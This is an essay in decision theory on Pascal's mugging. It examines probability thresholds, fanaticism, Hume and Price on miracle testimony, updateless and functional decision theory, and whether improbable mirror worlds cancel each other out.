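The simplest way to keep the coin is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero when making a decision. The passer-by can still believe that the spell has a 1 in a trillion chance of being real, and later evidence can still change her mind. But if her threshold is 1 in a billion, she ignores that chance when deciding, however many victims the stranger claims there will be.

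Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and a 2021 paper by Petra Kosonen in *Ethics* both defend ignoring small enough probabilities. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 for the weaker view that rational people may do this but don't have to. The table compares this method with the other two, starting from a weight of 1 in a trillion before any leverage penalty. The discounting column uses a threshold of 1 in a billion.

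| Victims claimed | Plain expected value | Leverage penalty | Value limited to 8 billion lives | Small probabilities ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 cents | 0.001 cents | 10 cents | nothing |
| 1 million | $10 | 0.001 cents | $10 | nothing |
| 8 billion | $80,000 | 0.001 cents | $80,000 | nothing |
| 10<sup>100</sup> | 10<sup>95</sup> dollars | 0.001 cents | $80,000 | nothing |

It is hard to justify setting the threshold at any particular probability. Suppose a factory has a 1.01 in a billion chance of killing a million people, and a new valve would reduce this to 0.99 in a billion. At $10 million per life, the improvement has an expected value of $200. With a threshold of 1 in a billion, the owner should count the original risk in full, at $10,100, and the reduced risk as zero. She should therefore be willing to pay $10,100 for the valve, but nothing for another valve that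 would remove the remaining risk.

The method also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If someone tosses a fair coin 30 times, every complete sequence of heads and tails has a probability just under 1 in a billion, so a person who ignores outcomes that unlikely ignores everything that could happen. Similarly, the stranger's spell falls below the threshold, but the probability that at least one of a billion such spells is in force may not, and the passer-by has no obvious reason to consider the spells separately instead of together.

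One repair is to rank all the outcomes of an act from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends, as long as their total probability is below the threshold. We then get the same result whether we describe the 30 tosses in detail or only count the heads, because the method uses the total probability of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as a given outcome. We still have to decide where to put the threshold.

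A more serious objection is that many people may follow the same rule. Suppose ten million people can each save 50 cents by skipping a precaution, and each skipped precaution creates a 1 in 10 million risk of killing someone. If they all ignore the risk, they save $5 million in total and kill one person on average. If the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person dies. Each person could truthfully call the danger they created negligible, but if a life is valued at $10 million, each 50-cent precaution would have prevented $1 of expected harm.

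A lower threshold makes this much less worrying. Suppose people ignore only risks below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. If everyone alive took a risk of that size five times a day for 70 years, they would kill about one person in total. But with that threshold, the passer-by could not ignore a spell with a weight of 1 in a trillion. As with bounded utility, discounting is easiest to defend when the weight of magic is so low that a threshold well below the risks of ordinary life would still exclude it.

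### The case for accepting the gamble

Fanaticism is the view that, for any modest good you could have for certain, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. Despite its pejorative name, several philosophers defend the view, or at least argue that the alternatives are worse. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) is among the best-known defences.

Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory favours giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

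Recklessness and timidity both look foolish in everyday life. Francis's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, describes a person who runs out of toilet paper because he won't risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops. Another person borrows £20,000 from a loan shark named "Killer Clive" for a party to celebrate the lottery win he expects tomorrow. A long chain of trades, unlike these examples, shows that a theory must have one of these faults.

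Suppose the passer-by is certain to save one life. Someone offers to exchange this for a 99.9% chance of saving ten. That seems an excellent trade, and so does the next one, which again keeps 99.9% of her chance and multiplies the prize by ten. After n trades her chance is 0.999<sup>n</sup> and the prize is 10<sup>n</sup> lives. It takes 693 trades for the chance to fall to about a half and 27,618 to bring it down to 1 in a trillion, since

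ln(10<sup>12</sup>) ÷ −ln(0.999) ≈ 27,618.

If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, a 1 in a trillion chance of saving 10<sup>27,618</sup> lives is better than saving one life for certain. The same reasoning works if she starts with a million lives, or continues trading until the chance is 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>. So to avoid fanaticism, she has to refuse one of the trades or give up transitivity.

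Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in a billion refuses the 20,713th trade, whatever the prize, because losing another tenth of one percent of her chance would take it just below the threshold. Someone who limits value to 8 billion lives becomes timid far earlier, while her chances are still excellent. After ten trades, she has a 99% chance of a prize that has reached her limit, so she refuses the eleventh even if it would save a trillion times as many people.

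Giving up transitivity creates its own problem. A person who thinks every trade is an improvement might pay a penny for each and spend $276.18 on the whole chain. If she still prefers one life for certain to the final gamble, she will pay another penny to go back to where she started. She could repeat this until she had no money left.

Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns people our choices cannot affect. Suppose a person thinks there is a limit to the total value of everything that ever happens. If many people in an ancient civilisation lived very happily, the total is already near that limit, and a risky plan to save billions of lives today can add little. If they were miserable, the same plan may be well worth trying. She would have to consult historians before deciding, even though nothing she does can change the past. A fanatic who adds up value without a limit can ignore those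 distant lives, because they add the same amount to every option.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2023), Jeffrey Sanford Russell objected that the general principles behind this style of argument conflict with fanaticism itself. One of these principles is that if a person knows she will prefer B to A whatever she learns, she should prefer B now.

The St Petersburg game shows how the conflict arises. Let X and Y be tickets for two separate plays of the game, with prizes in lives saved. A fanatic who goes by expected value would rather have a ticket than any finite prize. So whatever X wins, once she learns the result she would exchange it for Y, even if that meant giving up one life. By the principle, she should then prefer to make the exchange now, before she learns the result. But X and Y offer the same prizes with the same chances, so giving up a life to switch between them is absurd.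 Russell also found that narrower versions of the principles can still support fanaticism, so his objections weaken the case for fanaticism but don't show that it is false.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that our intuitions against fanaticism are untenable, because nobody can satisfy all of them without giving up other plausible principles. Someone who rejects fanaticism would have to accept some long shots and say which others a person may refuse.

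Even a fanatic would not necessarily leave the coin on the wall. She could instead give the dollar to a medical charity, where it might save a child who grows up to discover other dimensions full of people in need of help. This is absurdly unlikely, but perhaps no more so than the stranger's story. Fanaticism implies that some tiny chance of a large enough good would be worth her dollar, but it doesn't settle whether the stranger is offering such a chance.

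### Unlikely or outlandish?

So far, a 1 in a trillion chance has counted the same whether it comes from a spell or from 40 coin tosses. Patrick Kaczmarek thinks both sides are wrong to treat these chances alike. In his unpublished paper *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, he compares two requests for his pocket change. In the first, a shifty man promises to cast a magic spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days.

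Kaczmarek would walk away from the man with the spell but accept the warlord's offer, even if the two had the same expected value. A probability threshold can't explain this difference, since a threshold low enough to include the chance of snow in Los Angeles might also include the chance that the spell works. He thinks the difference is that the snow would be surprising but would fit what we already believe about weather, whereas a successful spell would force us to throw out our best understanding of the world.

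He first tries to measure this as distance between possible worlds. A world where a coin lands heads ten times in a row is unlikely but close to ours, because nothing about coins would have to change. A world where invisible goblins pull objects to the ground is far away, because we would have been wrong about the laws of nature, even though most of our everyday beliefs would still hold and rockets would still need fuel. On this version of the proposal, a person may ignore worlds that are far enough away.

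But we are sometimes unsure about the laws. Kaczmarek imagines a device in his garage that will destroy the world according to one theory of physics and do nothing according to another. If he gives each theory a 50% chance of being right, he clearly shouldn't switch it on. But if the destruction has a distance of 1 on the first theory and 100 on the second, its average distance is 50.5, which might be far enough to ignore. In another example, averaging distances leads a person to treat an event as certain even though she gives the theory behind it only a 2% probability.

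Kaczmarek's final proposal therefore brings probability back in. An outcome is outlandish if it occurs only in models of the world that a person scarcely believes, and if her combined credence (degree of belief) in those models is tiny. She may ignore outlandish outcomes when deciding. The disaster from the device in the garage is not outlandish, because one of two serious theories predicts it. The mugger's spell is outlandish, so she may treat his offer as a guaranteed loss of her change, however many people he promises to save. Kaczmarek thinks that this would let even a fanatic refuse the mugger. Martin Smith has independently proposed another way to discount possibilities for being far-fetched rather than merely improbable.

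The proposal depends on a distinction between objective chances and credences. The chance of 40 heads in a row is about 1 in a trillion because of how coins behave. A person who gives the spell the same probability is expressing how strongly she believes that a process for producing spells exists at all, not how often that process would succeed.

This makes a difference to the case of the ten million people. When they each ignore a separate 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, a death is quite likely. Now suppose they all ignore the same 1 in 10 million credence that spells are real, and each of them would kill one person if spells were real. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 99.99999% chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 10 million chance that ten million people do. Rounding down credences seems more reasonable when we can no longer predict that the shared policy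 will probably kill someone, although someone who cares only about expected value will find the two cases equally bad.

Kaczmarek points out a problem with his own rule. Suppose a person can choose between two outlandish bets with the same probability, one of which pays twice as much as the other. If she may ignore the larger prize without also ignoring the smaller one, the rule allows her to take the worse bet. He could avoid this by requiring people to ignore outlandish prizes, but he would rather let them bet on magic.

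The word "tiny" in his definition causes more trouble. It sets another threshold, this time for models of the world instead of single outcomes. Suppose a physicist gives a 1 in a billion credence to a theory on which her experiment will kill all 8 billion people, and no other theory predicts any danger. She may be allowed to ignore that theory, even though the expected loss is 8 lives, or $80 million at $10 million per life. A strange new physical effect and a spell can both be outlandish by this definition, even though physics has produced surprises much more often than magic has.

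The rule also gives no protection against a mugger who doesn't need magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger who asks Pascal to buy him a pint. The mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute probability that an everyday action will affect humanity's fate. A future with a very large number of people fits many serious models of the world, so Pascal can't call it outlandish. To refuse, Pascal would have to cap the total value of those lives, ignore a small chance that comes from ordinary causes, or argue that buying the drink is no more likely to help humanity than to harm it.

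## What if the magic seems to be happening?

Suppose the passer-by keeps her coin. The stranger mutters a word, and the coin rises from her palm and hangs in the air. A moment ago she gave his magic a weight of 1 in a trillion, and now she has to decide how to interpret what she sees.

### Hume and Price on miracles

David Hume gave the best-known answer in "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He thought we learn from experience both that dead people stay dead and how far to trust witnesses. When a witness reports a resurrection, the two conflict. Hume asked whether the event or a false report of it would be more surprising, and said he would "always reject the greater miracle". Testimony could therefore establish a miracle in principle, but only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

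A medical example shows why Hume's rule is appealing. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*, imagines a disease that affects one person in a million and a test that is right 99.9% of the time. Among a billion people, 1,000 have the disease and 999 of them test positive, but so do 999,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive is therefore about 1,000 times more likely to be healthy than ill. A test error is less surprising than the disease, so the rule gives the right answer.

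Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, thought the rule was wrong. He prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication, partly to refute Hume, according to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler 2018). Price pointed out that we rightly believe reports of very improbable events, such as lottery results. Suppose a newspaper misreports 1% of lottery results and reports that ticket 271828 won, out of a million tickets. A mistake by the newspaper is far more likely than a win for that ticket, so under Hume's rule it seems we should reject the report.

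But a mistaken report could have named any losing ticket. The chance that 271828 wins and the newspaper reports it correctly is 0.99 in a million. The chance that another ticket wins and the newspaper wrongly prints 271828 is 0.01 in a million, so the report is 99 times more likely to be true than false. Introductions work the same way. Mark Xu estimates that at most one person in a million has his name, yet people who hear him say it would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that it is on his driver's license. He must therefore be about 20 million times more likely to say it if it is his name than if it isn't.

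Price went too far in the other direction. He held that if a witness could not be mistaken, we should believe the report exactly as much as we trust the witness to be honest, whatever the event. Millican answers with a daily draw that has four possible results. A is the most common, B is 100 times less likely than A, C is 100 times less likely than B, and D is 100 times less likely than C. A newspaper clerk prints the correct letter 97% of the time and otherwise prints one of the three wrong letters at random. When the newspaper prints A, it is right 99.99% of the time. In about 101 million draws, it prints D 1,010,197 times, and only 97 of those reports are true.

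Mistakes about the lottery are spread over a million tickets, while mistakes about the draw fall on only three letters, so far more reports of D are false than true. The floating coin is more like D, because a conjuror chooses something that looks like magic rather than picking at random from a million improbable events. If every mistaken lottery report had named ticket 271828, the odds would have been more than 10,000 to 1 that a report of that ticket was false, which is roughly what Hume would have expected.

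Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), sets two requirements for any theory of evidence. It must allow that enough evidence could make even a resurrection credible, and it must give little credibility to most, perhaps all, of the miracles people have reported. The weight the passer-by gives to magic has to meet the same two requirements.

### Testing the floating coin

Suppose that before the coin rose, she would have put the chance of a trick or hallucination like this one at 1 in 10,000, making it 100 million times more likely than magic. She would be equally likely to see a floating coin under either explanation, so seeing one doesn't change that ratio.

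She could test for trickery by passing a hoop around the coin, swapping the coin for one from her purse, moving to another street, and asking someone to film what happens. Suppose real magic would pass every test, while a trick would pass each one only 1 time in 100. If the tests are independent, each success divides the odds against magic by 100. Four successes divide them by 100 million (100<sup>4</sup>), which makes magic and trickery equally likely. A fifth would make magic 100 times more likely than trickery. For the same reason, Price thought Hume had underestimated the force of several independent witnesses to a miracle.

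Real tests are rarely independent, because whatever lets a trick pass one test tends to let it pass the next. If she is hallucinating the coin, she can also hallucinate the hoop, the other street and the film. If one in a thousand of the trickery cases is a hallucination that would pass every test, the odds against magic stop falling at about 100,000 to 1.

| Tests passed | Odds against magic if the tests are independent | Odds if 1 in 1,000 trickery cases passes everything |
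|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million to 1 | 100 million to 1 |
| 1 | 1 million to 1 | 1.1 million to 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 to 1 | 110,000 to 1 |
| 3 | 100 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| 4 | even | 100,000 to 1 |

More tests of the same kind would then be a waste of time. She needs a test that a hallucination would probably fail, such as checking next week whether she still has the film and whether her friends can see the coin in it.

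She could also take this too far. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky criticises people who accept a small starting probability without question and then dismiss all evidence against it by saying they might be deluded. The same doubt would apply to their evidence for the small starting probability. If she explained away a year of filmed and witnessed spells as one long hallucination, no evidence could correct her belief.

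She may have to act long before she believes in magic. When the coin floats, the probability of magic rises from 1 in a trillion to about 1 in 100 million, because this rules out most of the worlds in which nothing strange happens. If real magic would mean that the stranger's threat is also true, and no mirror hypothesis offsets it, the expected benefit of leaving the coin is now $1,000, so she should comply even though she is almost certain that he is a conjuror. Ignoring probabilities below 1 in a billion wouldn't change this, because the probability of magic is now above that threshold.

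This result depends on how common tricks are. If 1 in 10 strangers who made such threats could use a trick to make a coin seem to float, seeing a coin float would raise the probability of magic only to about 1 in 100 billion. The expected benefit would be $1, equal to the cost of the coin.

### *Pascal's Muggle*

The leverage penalty makes a claim to decide the fate of N people less probable in proportion to N. It can keep a person from paying even when the evidence is spectacular. Yudkowsky calls such a person Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter novels.

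In his story, a man in shabby clothes offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. His victim puts the chance of this at about one in a googolplex and refuses. The man's clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in their folds, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. People in nearby streets scream. The victim accepts that the man has strange powers but still refuses to pay, because he is certain the man will not save a googolplex people.

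The refusal follows from the arithmetic. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so raising odds of one in a googolplex to even odds takes more than a googol bits. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain receives about a million bits a second from the eyes after early processing, which comes to about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits in a century. There is also a greater than one in a googolplex chance that the victim's neurons have rearranged themselves at random to produce the whole scene.

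A few days later, a colleague shows the victim some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and anyone alive today could affect whether those people exist. The rule meant to stop the victim from paying muggers therefore makes him reject the equations, however well they fit the data.

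The penalty is much easier to overcome at smaller scales. Yudkowsky supposes that the future of the reachable universe could contain about 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. He puts the prior probability of being in such a special position at around 10<sup>−68</sup>. Overcoming this takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which a person receives by looking around a room.

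Yudkowsky's attempted repair lets evidence change the victim's behavior without convincing him. The victim would have given less than a one in a billion chance of seeing the sky open, so when it does, he multiplies his probability that the mugger is telling the truth by a billion. That probability is still extremely small, but multiplying it by the number of lives gives at least a billion expected lives for five dollars, so he pays. Offering more lives wouldn't have helped the mugger, because only the strength of the evidence counts.

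The passer-by would behave sensibly under this rule. Before the coin floated, leaving it was worth a thousandth of a cent with the leverage penalty. Seeing it float makes magic about 10,000 times more probable, which raises the value to 10 cents, so she keeps the coin. After it passes one test, the value is about $10, so she leaves it on the wall.

Yudkowsky found this line of reasoning suspicious and too clever. A person who hands over five dollars under a burning sky while claiming to be almost perfectly certain that it will do no good doesn't seem to believe his own probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks that he himself would pay, admit that he had been wrong to give the claim such a low probability, and listen carefully to whatever the man said next. If a person gives a claim a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> and then sees evidence that favours it by 10 billion to 1, she should ask whether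 the evidence is weaker than it looks, and whether 10<sup>−100</sup> was ever a reasonable figure, rather than simply move to 10<sup>−90</sup>.

### Evidence that has not arrived

This reaction gives the mugger a new argument. If certain evidence would convince a person tomorrow, her probability today can't be too low for that evidence to overcome. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, no evidence that a human brain can receive has a likelihood ratio above about 10 to the power of 10<sup>26</sup>. A person who would be convinced by the burning sky must therefore already give the mugger's story a probability of at least about 1 in 10 to the power of 10<sup>26</sup>. The mugger can easily promise enough lives to make up for this, so she should pay now, before she sees the sky burn.

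The argument also applies to the passer-by. Suppose she claims to give the stranger's magic a weight of 10<sup>−301</sup>. After the coin floats, trickery is still 10<sup>297</sup> times more likely. Even if each success in an independent test favoured magic by 100 to 1, it would take 149 successes before magic became the better explanation. If she expects to change her mind after five or six, 10<sup>−301</sup> is not the weight she really gives it.

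Yudkowsky refuses to pay and accepts that he is being inconsistent. He compares himself to someone who hasn't worked out all the consequences of some mathematical axioms, and who might give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then see a helpful intermediate result and give the two together a 90% chance. This looks incoherent, because two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone, but people with limited time to think can't avoid such revisions. Similarly, if Yudkowsky saw the burning sky, he would learn that he had made a mistake in setting his prior, but he doesn't learn this by merely imagining it. He adds that people can imagine evidence for any number of incompatible stories, and if imagining evidence made each story more probable, the total probability would exceed 1.

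This is a good reason not to raise the probability of every story someone can imagine evidence for. It is less convincing from someone who already knows she would abandon her prior on seeing the evidence, because she could allow for the mistake now. Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments does this. It raised the spell's weight to about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, which is still too low to justify leaving the coin before anything floats. But six independent tests would make magic ten times more likely than trickery, and the case meets both of Earman's requirements.

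The same allowance does not protect against unlimited stakes, since a googolplex lives divided by 10<sup>15</sup> is still an enormous number. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, which defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying, concedes that later evidence can cause problems for that position. Someone who wants to be open to persuasion and still refuse the mugger today has to change something other than the starting probability, for example by limiting how much value the lives can add.

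### Deciding before the coin floats

An updateless person keeps to the policy that looked best before the coin rose, and by her old weights that policy is to comply, so she can't go on ignoring magic. With the original figures, the policy "if the coin floats, leave it on the wall" gains her 10 cents on average from the worlds where the magic is real. In the worlds with trickery, it costs her $1 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 cents on average. The gain is 1,000 times the cost, the same ratio as when she updated and compared $1,000 with $1.

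The two methods agree because the policy makes no difference in worlds where the coin never floats. They come apart when someone in another possible world reacts to what she would have done in this one. This happens in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads to people who would have paid. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, the original post, calls the predictor Omega. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

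0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

After the coin lands tails, paying brings no reward, and Omega will never repeat the game. According to the reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, people generally agree that a person should commit in advance to paying if she can. People disagree about whether she should pay if she has made no such commitment. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, she should keep the $100, while under updateless decision theory she should hand it over.

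One commenter on Nesov's post argues for paying by imagining that your neighbour Bob buys you a $100 ticket while you are out. Only two tickets are left and one of them wins $10,000, so yours was worth $5,000 when he bought it. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Most people would probably pay him. Another commenter replies that you will keep living near Bob and may want favours from him again, but you will never see Omega again.

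LessWrong's page also describes a symmetrical version. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if he predicts that you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay end up with $9,900, and people who consider only the outcome they can see get nothing. Ignoring the other outcome can therefore lose you money, but this doesn't settle the original puzzle, where the person who pays on tails never gets anything back.

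### The Bomb case

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a much harsher case. It criticizes functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed and which is closely related to the updateless view. Under FDT, a person should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor's simulation of her.

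In the Bomb case, you must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The Left box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor, who died long ago, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She was wrong once in every trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

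Under FDT, you should take Left. If your procedure chooses Left, the simulation almost certainly chose Left too, in which case there would have been no bomb. Valuing a life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left costs 10<sup>−17</sup> dollars on average, and the policy of taking Right costs about $100. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that requires anyone who knows exactly what each act will bring to choose the act with the best result. Here that act is taking Right, because taking Left means burning to death to save $100.

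Defenders of FDT reply that the example picks the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy fails, which is like criticising a good bet because it sometimes loses. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests seeing the choice as cooperation with your past self, who would have wanted you to take Left. MacAskill could accept that it is good to be the kind of person who takes Left, since he judges dispositions separately from acts and the best disposition overall can still produce a terrible act.

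MacAskill also doubts it is always clear when two systems run the same procedure. According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), if you predict that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42, you and the calculator both depend on the same function, addition. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might be computing the negative of each sum, or its makers might use the minus sign to mark positive numbers. He thinks nothing in the machine itself determines which is true. If so, it may also be unclear whether the predictor ran your procedure, in which case FDT has no definite recommendation.

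Anyone who met these boxes in real life would have to consider the possibility that a fraud always puts a bomb in Left. If the chance of this were 1 in 10,000, as we assumed for trickery with the coin, the policy of taking Left would cost $1,000 on average, ten times as much as taking Right. Even an updateless person should then take Right. The two sides disagree only if the chance of fraud is below 1 in 100,000, and in MacAskill's story it is zero.

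### If the sky turned green

The world in which you see the bomb starts with even less weight than the stranger's magic did, and FDT tells you to sacrifice yourself in it for the sake of the other worlds. In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to MacAskill, two participants argued about whether that makes sense. One of them called a situation impossible if, given what the agent would do, it doesn't happen or happens only with very low weight. Suppose a perfect predictor fills a large box only for people who would leave a small one behind. Someone who would take both boxes can imagine seeing the large one full, but for her that situation is impossible in this sense.

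The critic answered that if the sky turned green, he would act as if it had, rather than call it impossible. He cared about whatever world he was in, and he could not see how something that was happening to him might not be real. His opponent replied that a person's response to a green sky is well defined even if she never sees one, just as a program has a defined output for an input that nobody enters. On this view, seeing something doesn't prove that it is happening, because the person in an imagined case also sees it. The critic disagreed because he thought a program returns nothing unless someone runs it.

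The two participants disagreed less about what to do than this suggests. The defender of the updateless view said that how someone acts within a world should depend little on that world's share of reality. The share matters mainly when a choice helps one world at the expense of another, which can happen if a predictor in one world looks into the other. Omega and the bomb's owner are such predictors. When the passer-by's coin floats, nobody in an ordinary world is predicting her response, so both participants could advise her to fetch a hoop and test the coin.

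## Do improbable worlds cancel one another out?

Suppose the coin never rises, and the passer-by has only the stranger's threat to go on. She could refuse him by pointing to the mirror world, in which the same people die only if she leaves the coin on the wall. If that world has as much weight as the stranger's, she can keep her dollar however many victims he names. She doesn't have to argue about how improbable magic is, cap the value of lives, or ignore small probabilities.

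### How exact the balance has to be

With 1 million victims and a weight of 1 in a trillion, leaving the coin has an expected benefit of $10 before we count any mirror world. A mirror world with equal weight reduces this to zero. If the mirror world has only 0.9 times the weight of the stranger's world, the remaining benefit is $1, exactly the value of the coin. At 0.8 it is $2, so she should leave the coin on the wall.

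In the earlier notation, with q as the weight of the mirror world, she can keep the coin only if (p − q) × N × V is no more than c. The larger the stakes, the less p can exceed q.

| Victims claimed | Benefit with no mirror world | How far q can fall short of p |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 cents | any amount |
| 1 million | $10 | 10% |
| 8 billion | $80,000 | 0.00125% |
| 10<sup>100</sup> | 10<sup>95</sup> dollars | 1 part in 10<sup>95</sup> |

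Nobody can estimate the weight of a world with magic to within 10%. The figures for the stranger's spell have already ranged from 1 in a trillion to 10<sup>−301</sup>. So she can't show that the weights match by estimating each one, and needs an argument that they must be equal whatever their values.

### The many-gods objection

The oldest argument of this kind is the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* traces it to Denis Diderot, who remarked in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". J. L. Mackie later added that the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Kali or Odin might be right. James Cargile imagined a separate god for every real number *x*, who prefers contemplating *x* to any other activity. If we treat infinitely many gods even-handedly, each gets only an infinitesimal probability, which is less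 than Pascal's argument needs. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* also discusses the possibility that the probability is infinitesimal.

Diderot's imam offers a wager that competes with Pascal's but doesn't cancel it. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager* considers two gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. Either belief then has infinite expected value, so the wager gives no reason to choose one religion over the other, but a person who believes in neither god still does worse. Adding a god who saves everybody doesn't remove the believer's advantage, because she is also saved if her own god exists. To offset the wager, the non-believer needs a god who saves only non-believers. She doesn't have to believe in this god, as long as she gives him a probability above zero.

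When salvation is infinitely valuable, any such probability seems to be enough. Duncan thinks this proves too much. He imagines an urn with 999,999 black marbles and one white one, and two lottery tickets, one of which wins on black and the other on white. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet anyone would choose black. He therefore replaces infinity with H, an arbitrarily large finite number. Christian belief is then better than non-belief exactly when

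p<sub>c</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> > f / H,

where p<sub>c</sub> is the probability of the god who favours Christians, p<sub>s</sub> is the probability of the god who favours sceptics, and f covers the worldly costs and benefits of belief. Because H is so large, the right side is almost zero and the slightest difference in probability decides the matter. The passer-by's condition for leaving the coin, p − q > c / (N × V), has the same form. Yudkowsky likewise noted in *Pascal’s Mugging* that tiny differences in probability take over the decision when the stakes are vast but finite.

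Duncan then asks which god is more likely. Scripture gives the Christian god some support, though Duncan considers it extremely weak evidence, and no scripture supports a god who favours sceptics. Moral considerations favour the sceptics' god. Duncan thinks a perfect being would not make salvation depend on innocent beliefs, so he gives each god a probability of at most a small fraction of 1%. But a god who provides too little evidence of his existence and then rewards people for respecting that lack of evidence would be less appalling than one who denies them salvation for doing so. Duncan concludes that nobody can judge which god is more probable, so the wager supports neither choice.

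Not knowing which probability is larger doesn't show that the two cancel. They cancel only if their difference is zero, and with a large enough H, a difference of 1 part in 10<sup>50</sup> could still matter more than everything else in a person's life.

### Raised arms and No-mega

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel applies the symmetry argument to remote possibilities in general. He supposes there is a 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> chance of a deity who will give him 10<sup>50</sup> lifetimes of pleasure if he raises his arms above his head. Raising them would then bring one expected lifetime of pleasure for a moment's effort. He keeps his arms down because he can just as easily imagine a deity who rewards the opposite, and he has no sense that unlikely deities would, on balance, favor either choice. He also sees no argument that gives him reason to look for an asymmetry. He does think there are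 arguments for taking seriously the chance that he is dreaming, and he sometimes lets such doubts affect what he does.

Schwitzgebel calls these possibilities only approximately symmetrical. If the deities who like raised arms outweighed the opposing ones by 1%, raising his arms would still bring him an expected hundredth of a lifetime, or nearly ten months for someone who lives to 80. His two other defences are that an enormous number of happy years may not be enormously better than one year, and that he would accept missing a remote gain to avoid an almost certain loss. If 10<sup>50</sup> lifetimes were worth only 10<sup>30</sup> units to him, this diminishing value would make a 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> chance of them negligible even with no opposing deity, so the symmetry would add little.

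A participant in the online discussion of counterfactual mugging invented a mirror image for Omega, the predictor in that puzzle. No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega's request for $100, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. He asks no questions and offers no choices. In a follow-up puzzle, you have a magic box. No-mega comes out with probability r, and otherwise Omega comes out, tosses his coin and carries on as usual. Before opening the box, you can commit yourself to a policy:

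paying Omega is worth (1 − r) × $4,950,

refusing him is worth r × $10,000.

Paying and refusing have equal expected value when r is about 0.33, so committing to pay is better if No-mega is less likely than that. If both characters are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 on average and paying $2,475, because No-mega rewards refusers every time while Omega rewards payers only on heads. Equally weighted worlds therefore cancel only if their stakes also match. In the passer-by's case, a mirror world with half the weight but twice as many victims would exactly balance the stranger's world.

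### What could upset the balance?

The stranger's words are the most obvious reason the possibilities might not cancel out. In the comments on *Pascal’s Mugging*, one reader argued that the stranger's threat cancels out in the same way as the possibility that typing QWERTYUIOP causes vast suffering somewhere. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others replied that someone with powers from outside the world may not behave like people in general, that an ordinary man who opens with such a story is probably lying for profit, and that a being with real powers might threaten people only to test them.

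These replies make the stranger less reliable, but for the two versions of his story to cancel out, he must be no more reliable than chance. Suppose the worlds in which the spell depends on the passer-by's coin have a total weight of 2 in a trillion, divided between his version and the mirror version. With 1 million victims, she should leave the coin if his version has more than 52.5% of that weight. With 8 billion victims, just over 50.0003% is enough.

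The complexity prior doesn't guarantee a balance either. A program for the stranger's spell has to include a condition such as "unless there is a coin on the wall", and the mirror program needs "if there is a coin on the wall". In some programming languages one of these may take an extra bit, which halves that program's weight, so the choice of language can determine whether leaving the coin helps or hurts. With 1 million victims, if the mirror program is one bit longer, leaving the coin does $5 of expected good. If it is one bit shorter, q is twice p, and leaving the coin does $10 of expected harm.

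Ordinary experience can even favour the mirror world. If the spell operated every night and killed 10,000 people whenever the wall was bare, somebody would have noticed long ago, because the wall is nearly always bare. A spell that kills only when a coin is lying there could have escaped notice for years. The stranger can avoid this evidence by saying that his spell starts tonight, but it would count against a story about an ancient curse.

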